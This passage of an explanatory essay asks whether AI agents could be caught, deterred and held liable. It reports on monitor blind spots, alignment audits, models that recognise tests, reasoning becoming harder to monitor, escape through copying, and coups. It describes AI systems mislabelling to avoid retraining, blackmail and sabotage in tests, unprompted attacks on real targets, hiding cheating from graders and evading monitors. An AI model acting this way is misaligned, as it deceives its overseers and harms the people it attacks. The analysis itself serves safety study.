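Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were right only 91 percent of the time. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of these "errors" are judgement calls, and the results may be less extreme where the right answer is clear.

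*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds somewhat more independence in another panel, where ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. The errors of two judges that differed only in the random seed of their training had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Using different models therefore makes errors less correlated, but not independent.

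Suppose one monitor misses 5 percent of breaches. A second, independent monitor would reduce this to 0.25 percent. If their misses have a correlation of 0.39, as in Kohli's panel, both miss

0.05² + 0.39 × 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 2.1%

of breaches. The second monitor still catches more than half of what the first misses, but over eight times as many breaches get through as independence would suggest.

Software engineers ran into the problem of shared failures long before language models. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in which 27 programmers wrote the same program without talking to one another. The hope was that a majority of the programs would always be right, but the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independent ones would. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that a repeat with 48 programs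 by AI coding agents also found many shared failures. The paper argues that a model is unlikely to detect or test for the kind of flaw it wouldn't come up with on its own. Still, later work on human programmers found that several versions can be more reliable than one even when they are not independent.

A monitor may also share the motives of the agent it is watching, which is more serious than sharing its blind spots. In the labelling experiment, the refusals came from a Claude model. When the prompt said that an honest label would help train away such refusals, the five Claude judges gave the wrong label in 62 to 86 percent of cases, while four judges from other developers did so in 1 to 14 percent. The researchers had picked refusals that Claude models tend to approve of, so other companies' judges might have mislabelled a different set of transcripts more often. But if a Claude agent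 had sabotaged a project for the same reasons, a Claude monitor might well have let it pass.

Mythos Preview's wrong labels fell from 85.6 to 6.7 percent when a stricter prompt stated that even an ethical refusal counts as non-compliance. In most of the remaining cases it gave no usable label, so people can at least see that something needs their attention. A developer can also use another company's model as the monitor and avoid telling it what will happen to its labels.

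### Better behaved than any human society

AI instances that share weights share good dispositions as well as bad ones. If a developer trains one model that reliably follows rules, the developer can run 10,000 copies that do the same, whereas no government can make all its citizens equally disposed to follow the law.

Training has already made a large difference in some tests. Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 chances to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime, and it misbehaved in 22 percent of cases on average. Training it on examples in which an AI behaved well in similar situations reduced the rate only to 15 percent. When the examples also gave ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3 percent. Training it on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised people on their own ethical dilemmas, worked at least as well.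 This suggests the model had learned something more general than how to pass that test.

Developers can also test a model for a disposition to break rules before they release it. They can tempt it 300 times with no memory of earlier attempts, which an employer can't do with a job applicant. If 300 independent runs of a scenario produce no misconduct, the developer can be about 95 percent confident that the true rate in that scenario is below 1 percent. By that standard, a model could be better behaved than the Swedish population, at least in the situations the developer thought to test.

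The Jerusalem Post reports that Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onwards have scored perfectly on Anthropic's agentic misalignment tests. Haiku 4.5's score is weaker evidence of good behavior because Anthropic had trained it on scenarios resembling the tests, and Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training can hide a fault without fixing it. Sonnet 4.5, which had the same kind of training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests but misbehaved more than later models in unfamiliar situations. Claude Opus 4.5 also scored perfectly, without such training. But in the newer scenarios, it interfered with the experiment without permission in 8 of 20 runs, though it told the team each time, and it tampered with the founder's records in 2.

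A model may also behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. In work that Lynch and colleagues cite, researchers suppressed the internal signs that Sonnet 4.5 knew it was being tested, and its blackmail rate rose from zero in the ordinary test to about 7 percent. At that rate, about 700 of 10,000 instances facing the same temptation would resort to blackmail.

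## Would a single AI instance be too weak to do lasting harm?

Seven hundred blackmailers could do a company a lot of damage, but they wouldn't threaten a country if each worked alone and was no stronger than the people trying to stop him. Most human rule-breakers are like this, because a few opponents acting together can physically restrain almost anyone. An AI instance has no body to restrain, and its strength depends on what it can do by itself, how many copies of it can run, and how much it needs human help.

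### What one instance can do

METR tracks the first of these in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, times them, and runs AI agents on the same tasks. A model's *50 percent time horizon* is how long a task would take a human if METR predicts the model will succeed at it half the time. The agent usually finishes several times faster than a person would.

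In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its time-horizon measurements and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. So METR can now say little about the strongest agents beyond that they can often do about two days of skilled work.

These tasks are tidier than most real work because each is self-contained and has a clear measure of success. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. It also compares the agents to a new employee or contractor, who would take longer than someone who already knew the project. This limitation matters less for crime than for ordinary jobs, since an intruder in someone else's network is also new to it.

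The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures hacking more directly. In its simulation "The Last Ones", a model has to complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network. In results from May 2026, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also finished "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had finished Cooling Tower in an earlier round of tests, covered in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI had already found that Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on shorter expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

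The simulations leave out some of the hardest parts of a real attack. The model starts with a foothold inside the network, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that AISI also told the model to attack and gave it access to networks with known kinds of weakness. But AISI limited how much text the models could process, which probably made them look weaker than they were, and both developers have since released newer models.

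Some of those newer models have attacked real targets. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that AISI identified 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol during a test. AISI confirmed that agents had attacked real people and organisations without being told to, though it knew of no real-world harm.

A single instance can do some of what a skilled human hacker does over several days. That's worrying, but countries already survive skilled human hackers. If each instance could do no more than one hacker, and that stayed true, it would still count as individually weak.

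### What copying adds

Unlike a human hacker, an AI instance could make a thousand copies of itself if it had access to its own weights and enough hardware to run the copies.

More copies mean more attempts. If a model succeeds in 3 attempts out of 10, as Mythos Preview did on "Cooling Tower", and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of ten copies succeeds is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%

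In a real network, the first failures might alert the owner. Attempts by copies of one model aren't fully independent either. METR tested an agent running on GPT-5, a 2025 model, on tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Extra attempts would help only on the tasks with mixed results.

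Copies also help with work that can be split up. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in an hour. Much crime can be split up in the same way, with a separate copy writing to each potential victim of a fraud or searching each part of a large program for flaws. In a commentary on AI risk, O'Reilly singles out this ability to act at new volumes and speeds as a danger in itself.

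AI companies already run large numbers of agents internally. OpenAI launched tens of thousands for the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, though fewer may have been running at once.

Holden Karnofsky made an early argument from numbers on his blog Cold Takes in 2022, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He wanted to show that AI could be dangerous without being cleverer than people. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a company that has just trained a model can use the same computers to run a great many copies. Karnofsky assumed that training the first human-level AI would take about 10³⁰ calculations and that running it would take about 10¹⁴ per second. The training hardware could then run it for

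10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

That is enough to run 300 million copies for a year, equal to about 6 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, gives a much wider range. It estimates that an AI company could afford between 1 million and 10 billion human-level copies by 2030. The range is so wide partly because nobody knows how much computation a human brain does.

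But Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that the copies coordinate against humanity, and his conclusion depends heavily on that assumption. If most of the 300 million copies obeyed the law, they could help stop the others. He also dismisses the idea that rival companies' AIs would balance one another, because he has already assumed that they are all on the same side.

Copying has another effect that doesn't need such large numbers. Human rule-breakers are weak partly because opponents can outlast them, but a copied agent survives as long as any copy does. Suppose that 500 copies are running on servers around the world, and investigators have an independent 99 percent chance of finding each one. The chance that they find all of them is

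0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%

and a single survivor with enough hardware could replace the rest. The true odds would probably be better, because copies of one model tend to have the same ideas about where to hide. Investigators who find one may learn how to find others. Still, arresting one burglar ends his career, whereas shutting down one copy may achieve nothing.

### Coups without accomplices

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are mainly concerned with people who use AI to seize power. They point out that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers who might refuse to help. They argue that advanced AI systems loyal to a single leader could replace these people, and the leader would then need hardly anyone's consent.

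One of their examples of refusal is the "Saturday Night Massacre" of October 1973, when President Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general and his deputy both refused and left office. The next official in line dismissed the prosecutor, but the refusals helped set off a public outcry that forced Nixon to accept a replacement. Refusal can work by slowing a leader down and alerting everyone else that something is wrong.

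Suppose a plot needs 100 officers, and each has a 95 percent chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.6%

If 100 copies of one model replace them and all make the same choice, the chance is 95 percent. The gap would be smaller in practice because real officers don't decide independently. But a plotter who sounds out an officer also risks arrest, whereas a leader with private access to a model could try a thousand wordings of an illegal order and keep the one that works, without anyone learning about the other 999.

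Shared weights could also strengthen the safeguard, because if a model reliably refused illegal orders, every copy would refuse them. But the law isn't always clear, and leaders have legitimate authority too. Davidson and his co-authors imagine a military that buys robots during a crisis and has them trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. They also worry that the head of an AI company could order its AI systems to build a secret loyalty to him into the next generation of models, which might later control weapons for the government.

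In 2025 they thought it would still be very hard to build such hidden loyalties into a major model without anyone noticing. Robots that could replace soldiers also don't exist yet. But a coup may not need to replace a whole army, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough when other forces didn't intervene.

A human plotter who uses AI to seize power might not keep it. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups*, a forum post about the report, argues that the plotter has to trust AI systems to seize power for him and can't easily use people to control those systems at the same time. If the AI has aims of its own, he has removed the people who might have stopped it. So the need for human help matters even to someone who worries only about AI acting alone.

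### Does power depend on more than ability?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that more capable AI would gain power so readily. They set out their view in the essay *AI as Normal Technology* and explained it further in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). They define power as the ability to change one's surroundings, and argue that many of the limits on it lie outside an AI system. A model that improves its own design doesn't automatically get a bank account, a factory or permission to run a power station. People have to grant it these things, and organisations change slowly. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks.

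Narayanan and Kapoor use slow adoption mainly to predict economic effects. Their case for safety is instead that people can keep AI under control even if it has bad aims, and that doing so isn't especially hard. For misuse by people, they rely on what they call resilience. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, this means spreading defences across society instead of relying on a single barrier. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubts both that people will adopt advanced AI slowly and that control is enough if the AI's aims are bad.

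Slow adoption buys time, but only until people have adopted the technology. It also does little to restrain an AI that is breaking into computer systems. Narayanan and Kapoor say risks arise when people deploy AI rather than when they develop it, yet the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test inside OpenAI. One could reply that giving agents tools and a network connection already counts as deployment. In that case, deployment can happen very quickly, long before hospitals or airlines buy the technology.

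Limits on access, such as passwords and isolated networks, will weaken as models get better at hacking, unless defenders use the same models to repair flaws faster than attackers find them. The need for human cooperation, by contrast, will weaken only if somebody decides to replace soldiers and officials with models, however capable the models become. A country could keep people in the most important posts for as long as it was willing to accept the expense and delay, but it may not be willing for long if it fears a rival's faster, cheaper army.

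### Switching off the computers

Every AI instance runs on chips that need electricity and sit in a building somewhere. This dependence on hardware is the most durable of the limits, because no increase in intelligence removes it. It also caps the number of copies, since copying a model doesn't create the hardware to run it. The cap may be high, though. On Karnofsky's figures, a group of AIs that controlled only 1 percent of the training hardware could run 3 million copies for a year.

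Karnofsky accepts that the off switch would hinder AIs that turned against people, but he doesn't find it very reassuring. He suggests that they could use payment, deception or threats to get people to rent servers for them, so that the servers would appear to belong to an ordinary human business. They could also pretend to do their assigned work while using a company's computers for something else. If the world ran very few AIs, there would be more spare hardware for a single escaped AI to use. Karnofsky offers these as illustrations, and each requires a lot to go right for the AIs. Together they show that the switch protects people only if someone knows which computers to switch off and has the authority to do it.

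Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, where the developer can't shut it down. In July 2026, British and American government testers assessed Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI planned to release this way. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it did significantly worse than the best recent models, including on "The Last Ones". So for now, the AI models most capable of dangerous hacking mostly run in data centres whose owners can shut them down. If open-weight models keep improving, they will eventually match the abilities of today's best models while running on computers that no single company controls.

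Using the switch can also become too harmful. OpenAI could stop a test without much loss, but a country whose hospitals, banks and power grid ran on one model would badly hurt itself by shutting it down, and might hesitate for hours or days when it needed to act in minutes. It could reduce the damage by keeping a second model from another developer, or enough trained staff, ready to take over.

For autonomous weapons, Davidson and his co-authors recommend a remote off switch that works without the AI's cooperation. An army could keep such a switch however capable its robots became. The army would have to guard it, because a plotter who got hold of the switch could disable the forces meant to stop him.

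## Could a rule-breaking AI instance be caught and punished?

An off switch doesn't help until somebody notices that an AI system is breaking the rules and works out whose system it is. In July 2026, Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI about an attack by the time OpenAI realised that its own models were behind it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* says this realisation came a week or more after the agents first misbehaved. But the agents left a record of nearly everything they did, which few human offenders do, and Hugging Face was able to reconstruct about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days.

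### Evidence that no human suspect leaves

Someone with access to a model can put it in the same situation hundreds of times, changing one detail each time, which helps to separate a lasting tendency from a fluke. A detective can't do this with a human suspect. METR wants independent investigators of serious incidents to be able to rerun the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Investigators could also retrain a model without part of its data to find out whether that part caused the behaviour. METR admits that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Investigators would have many cases to study, since METR's May 2026 report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

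A fault in one copy is also evidence about all the others. Suppose 10,000 instances of one model each have an independent 1 percent chance of breaking a rule, and reviewers read the records of 500 of them. The chance that they come across at least one breach is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

That one case can alert the developer to a problem in every copy. But the reviewers have to recognise a breach when they see it. If they recognise only one in ten, the chance of finding at least one falls to about 39 percent.

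### How often audits succeed

Developers try to find such faults before release through alignment audits, in which people or AI agents look for bad tendencies that a model may be hiding. Researchers test these audits by planting a fault in a model and seeing whether auditors find it.

Auditors do well when the model doesn't try to hide. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's audit on three models trained to sabotage the company but not to conceal it. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three and didn't flag either of two harmless models.

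Rule-breaking is harder to catch when the AI conceals it. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and had four teams look for it. Several succeeded, but *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that they relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without those samples failed. An outsider who suspects a company's model will usually lack such samples too.

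Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues ran a much larger test in *AuditBench* (2026). They gave each of 56 versions of a language model one of 14 bad habits, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and trained it not to confess. An AI auditor questioned each version and then made ten guesses about its habit. At least one guess was right in 35.5 percent of audits. The best additional tool used a helper model to write many varied prompts for the version being audited, and it raised this rate to 58 percent. Tools for reading the model's internal activity helped less, and one made the auditor do considerably worse.

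Results varied widely around these averages. The basic auditor found a habit concerning animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17. When it could also read reports from another automated tester, it found the animal welfare habit in 37 audits and the deference habit in 41. Results also depended on how a model had acquired its habit. The best tool found more than 80 percent of the habits that models had learned from written descriptions, but it added little when models had learned from examples and had received the stronger of two kinds of training against confessing.

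*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which one team prepared five models, some of which deliberately did worse on tests than they could, and a team of auditors tried to identify which ones. After 160 hours, the auditors had classified one of the five correctly and wrongly accused all three innocent models. With permission to retrain the models, they got two right. Tossing a coin would get 2.5 right on average. Five models are too few to establish a success rate, but evidence of this quality shouldn't be used to punish anyone.

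Anthropic has since developed a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences. Auditors who had the tool but no training data found a misaligned model's hidden motive 12 to 15 percent of the time, compared with less than 3 percent without it, according to the blog summary *Original post: Natural Language Autoencoders*. The translations sometimes contain invented details, and producing them takes a lot of computing power.

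In all of these exercises, researchers planted the faults. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that auditing tools may not work as well on faults that arise naturally. They could also work better on natural faults, which Taylor and colleagues suspect are easier to find than those a skilled team has planted to fool auditors.

### Models that recognise tests

An AI that can tell when it is being tested could follow the rules only during tests, much as a restaurant that knows its inspection date can clean the kitchen the night before. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models several hundred records of AI at work, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were tests. Given one record of each kind, the weakest model would pick out the test 76 percent of the time and the strongest 89 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.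 The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their company's older ones.

Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit because they asked the models directly, and a model busy with a task may never consider the question. But their method assumes that the models answered honestly, which evidence from inside the models doesn't require. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites internal signs of test recognition in about 26 percent of the problems in a popular coding test and 16 percent of a test for destructive behaviour, but in less than 1 percent of real conversations. Developers often count how many times a model writes that it may be in a test, but *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) warns that such counts may be unreliable, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

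This makes some encouraging results harder to interpret. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained models not to scheme (pursue hidden aims by deceiving people). Covert misbehaviour fell, but the models also became more aware of their situation. *The Evaluation Differential* suggests that part of the improvement may have come from the models recognising tests.

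A model that recognises a test may also behave worse than usual, because it expects no real consequences. Tests can make a model look better or worse than it is, so developers also need to watch what models do in real use.

### Reasoning that gives less away

Investigators learned about the July agents' motives mostly from their chain of thought, the reasoning they wrote out as they worked. This reasoning has become less informative in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Astra also sometimes evaded its monitors in tests where OpenAI pushed it to do so. OpenAI says that its findings come largely from such adversarial tests, and that it has seen no evidence of the model hiding reasoning inside ordinary text.

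OpenAI also says Astra is better behaved than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But if the monitors that raise these flags rely partly on the model's reasoning, some of the drop could come from Astra revealing less in its reasoning.

OpenAI's chief scientist is "deeply worried" by the trend, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. According to the commentary *Astra is hard to monitor*, reading a model's reasoning will very likely no longer serve its present purpose in a year. Fortune (2026) reports that several experts worry less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other developers may go further and build models whose reasoning nobody can read. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, wants OpenAI to lead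 the way towards an industry standard.

Readable records also don't help if nobody has time to read them. Reviewing the 17,600 actions at Hugging Face, at one minute each, would take one person more than seven working weeks. OpenAI now runs automated monitoring whenever outside customers use Astra with tools. This handles the volume, but an AI monitor may share the blind spots of the model it watches.

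### Deterring an agent that will soon end

People punish one another to deter crime, take away the means of committing it, compensate victims and reform offenders. Even if monitors catch an AI instance breaking a rule, all four aims are hard to achieve because the instance ends with its task, owns nothing and has thousands of copies.

A penalty that comes after an instance has ended can deter it only if it cares about something that outlasts it, such as its task, its copies or its model's future behaviour. Some models do seem to care about their future behaviour. In the labelling experiment by Lynch and colleagues, Claude models gave false labels when honest ones would have helped developers train away refusals the models approved of. The threat of retraining can therefore influence a model, but here it led to deceit instead of obedience.

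In July, the prospect of failing the grader's check likewise led agents to hide their cheating instead of stopping. Agents with impossible tasks were certain to fail if they were honest, so they lost nothing by cheating. The threat of failure might have deterred more cheating if agents could also have earned credit for reporting that a task was impossible.

### Who is the offender?

A penalty can deter only if it falls on an agent that minds it. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna gets the blame for everything and Betty doesn't care about her, Betty has no reason to behave. If instead both twins are happy as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to whatever Betty does, and only punishing both will stop them.

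AI instances could resemble either version of the twins. If each cares only about its own task, shutting one down won't deter the others. If all copies of a model share a goal, shutting one down is hardly a loss to any of them, and only a penalty for the whole group would matter. Some of the July agents gave up their own chances so that others could succeed, much as Anna does when she confesses. But the group that shared a goal included two models and many separate tasks, so it matched neither case exactly.

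Arbel and colleagues also imagine someone who lets an AI assistant speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out several cheap open-source agents. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. By then the open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody can tell which agent decided to use that network.

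One response is to hold only humans responsible. Arbel and colleagues quote the legal scholar Jack Balkin, who sees the key question as how to divide rights and duties among human beings. They object that this would be like holding only Walmart, and never the employee, responsible when an employee commits murder. An employer often can't foresee such a crime, but the employee can easily avoid it. As evidence that AI can also respond to legal penalties, they offer an online simulation in which language models change their behaviour as the penalties change.

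The comparison has a weakness, because an employee can lose money or go to prison, while an AI instance currently has little to lose. A model that responds to an imaginary fine in a simulation may ignore a real one paid from somebody else's account. Arbel and colleagues would address this by letting AI systems run companies whose property a court could seize.

If only humans are liable, it still isn't clear which humans. *Operational Agency* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an AI system for a report on market trends. The system sends out other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user's request was legal, and the developer may never have known about it. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, warns that people who design or run agents may point to the agents' autonomy to escape blame. He describes a more practical approach, which is to consider who could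 have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it.

For the attack on Hugging Face, both considerations point to OpenAI, which trained the models, ran the test with some safeguards off and can afford to pay. The two considerations may conflict for the market report, where the user might have been able to limit what the agents did but might have no money to compensate anyone.

### The judgment-proof problem

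A person is *judgment-proof* if he can't pay what a court orders him to pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that this weakens deterrence as well as leaving victims without full compensation. Someone with $30,000 treats a possible liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because that is all he can lose.

Suppose an activity has a 2 percent chance of causing $100,000 of harm, and a $500 precaution would halve the risk. The precaution prevents $1,000 of expected harm, so it is worth taking. The injurer pays for every accident under strict liability, but under a negligence rule he pays only if he skipped the precaution.

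| Injurer's assets | Expected saving from the precaution, strict liability | Expected saving from the precaution, negligence rule | Does he spend the $500? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $0 | No |
| $30,000 | $300 | $600 | Only under the negligence rule |
| $100,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 | Yes |

The negligence rule works better on the man with $30,000 because taking the precaution frees him from all liability. Neither rule has any effect on someone who owns nothing, and an AI instance today owns nothing. Many instances will also have ended before anyone can sue. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, call an injurer who never comes to court a "disappearing defendant" and treat such disappearances as a separate failure of liability.

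Shavell considers several remedies. The threat of prison can restrain a person who has no money, but not an AI instance. Requiring anyone who takes up a risky activity to have a minimum level of assets would ensure that some money is available, but it would also exclude careful people who could afford the average harm but not the worst case. Compulsory insurance avoids this problem, and it encourages care if insurers can see how careful their customers are and charge them accordingly. If insurers can't, customers may take less care than before, since they no longer risk their own money. Detailed logs could make it easier for insurers to check how careful AI operators are than how careful drivers are.

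Courts can also extend liability to someone who has money and some control over the injurer, as when an employer pays for an employee's mistake. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh describe two similar options for AI agents: tying each agent to a legally responsible human, or making the agent a legal person with its own assets.

A rich company can be judgment-proof too if the harm is large enough. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses. An AI developer could be in the same position if its model disabled a country's banks or power grid.

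### Shutdown and retraining

Shutting down an instance removes its means of doing harm, as prison does for a person, but shutdown is permanent and requires no confinement. However, another copy can take up the same work. Stopping every copy may mean withdrawing the model, which also stops all its honest work.

Retraining looks even better when compared with prison, which Nagin found either has no effect on reoffending or slightly increases it. In the game Taylor and colleagues describe, training on a single correct answer restored full performance in every underperforming model, even though the auditors couldn't reliably tell which models were underperforming. A developer can therefore retrain every suspected model without first proving which ones broke the rules. It would be gravely wrong to treat people this way, but for a model it may be ordinary maintenance. Anthropic has already built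 an agent, A3, that repairs safety faults by retraining models, with very little human help.

But training on other kinds of task did not work in the game, so a developer has to know roughly where the fault lies. Taylor and colleagues also caution that artificial faults may be easier to remove than ones that come from a model's own goals. If the model recognises the test used to check the result, the developer may only have taught it to pass that test. The developer should at least keep the old weights so that investigators can still run the earlier model.

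Both remedies are in the hands of the developer, which profits from the model and also holds most of the evidence against it. Suppose that withdrawing a faulty model would cost its developer $200 million in sales, while leaving it in use carries a 5 percent chance of $10 billion in harm. The expected harm is $500 million, so the developer should withdraw it. But if the company has only $3 billion, its expected liability is

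0.05 × $3 billion = $150 million

and it makes more money by leaving the model in use. A regulator with the power to order a shutdown could overrule it, provided that someone outside the company had seen enough evidence to justify the order. Such an order would not reach copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers, though.

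## Which institutions have been proposed for AI agents?

A court can't fine an AI instance that owns nothing. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes giving AI systems the rights to hold property, make contracts and sue those who harm them, as companies already can. Matthew Barnett's case for relying on incentives supports a similar approach, but Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, model theirs using game theory.

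### The game under present law

The AI systems they have in mind are about as capable as people and have goals that their owners don't share. Under current law, such a system is property. Its owner will want to shut it down or retrain it, because it uses valuable computing power on things he doesn't care about. If the system can foresee this, it will want to stop him, and since the police and courts would take his side, it may have to disempower people in general. Each side can attack the other or ignore it.

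| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI ignores humans | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 1,000 instead of 0 if the other attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other doesn't. So both attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like that of the two farmers at harvest time. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects its owner to shut it down.

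A right not to be deleted might help a little. Suppose that owners can still make the AI work for them but can't delete it, and that obeying is then worth 1,500 to the AI and 3,500 to humans. The AI prefers this to war, which is worth 1,000 to it, and humans prefer it to leaving the AI alone, which is worth 3,000 to them. But the peace depends on the numbers. If a one-sided attack brought 3,999 instead of 5,000, the two sides would have only 3,999 to divide, which is too little to give the AI more than 1,000 and humans more than 3,000.

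Trade gives humans and AIs more to divide. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, with a court ready to make either side pay if it cheats. Salib and Goldstein value each honest deal at 3 for each side. Attacking could gain a side 5,000, but only once, while deals can continue. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned 5,001. Property rights and the right to sue protect these deals. Without property rights, the owner could confiscate the AI's payment, and without the right to sue, the owner could threaten to destroy the AI unless it accepted worse terms.

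The proposal is mainly meant to make rule-breaking *rare* by making honest trade more profitable than crime. An AI would also no longer be judgment-proof, so a court could collect damages from it.

### How much trade peace would need

The figure of 1,667 relies on an odd assumption. In the model, an attacker ends up with 5,000 in total whenever it attacks, so it forfeits everything it earned before. A real AI would presumably keep the computing power it had already bought. In that case, past deals don't matter, and the AI compares an attack only with the trade still to come. If *d* is the chance after each deal that there will be another, trade is worth more when

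3/(1 − *d*) > 5,000, or *d* > 99.94%

Salib and Goldstein say that giving less weight to the future would generally just raise the number of deals required. But if the future counts for too little, no number of deals is enough to keep the peace. This happens with their payoffs if trade has a 0.1 percent chance of ending after each deal, which makes all future deals together worth 3,000. The payoffs are only illustrations, though, and if each deal were worth 30, peace could last even with a risk of almost 0.6 percent.

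Even when trade is worth more than war, each side will still attack if it expects the other to. Suppose that trade is worth 6,000 to the AI in the long run, and that it puts the chance of humans trading peacefully at *p*. It gets nothing if it trades and they attack. So it trades when

6,000*p* > 5,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*), or *p* > 50%

If trade is worth 10,000, a 17 percent chance is enough. This is one reason Salib and Goldstein want to grant the rights early, before AI systems are dangerous. People would then be giving up profits they could easily have kept, which would make their peaceful intentions easier to believe.

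### If AI becomes much stronger or stops needing people

Salib and Goldstein expect the rights to matter only for AI systems of moderate power. People can control weaker systems without granting them rights, and a system that could defeat humanity while losing almost nothing would have little reason to respect a contract. So the proposal depends on AI systems being *individually weak* to some degree, but it does nothing to make them weak.

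People and AIs could keep trading even after AIs do every job better than people. Salib and Goldstein give the example of Alice, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty needs an hour and charges $300. Alice hires her anyway, because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. Similarly, an AI that was short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers so it could use all its chips for more valuable work. But if it was short of energy, which people also need to live, it would do better to take the energy and let them starve.

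Being worth hiring doesn't guarantee a living wage either. In an interview, AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), the host Daniel Filan points out that AI systems might pay people less than they need to survive, or find it too much trouble to explain a task to them. Salib agrees that both could happen, and that if humans and AIs could foresee a date in the near future when trade would stop being worthwhile, they would probably fight now. He relies on nobody being sure of that date, and on people using the time before it to make a good outcome more likely.

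Rights could even bring the date closer, since an AI could spend its earnings on becoming more powerful. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to these rights. An AI would not be allowed to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve itself without human oversight, and it might have to report what it used its computing power for. They would also give it no right to copy itself freely, because many coordinated copies could make war attractive again.

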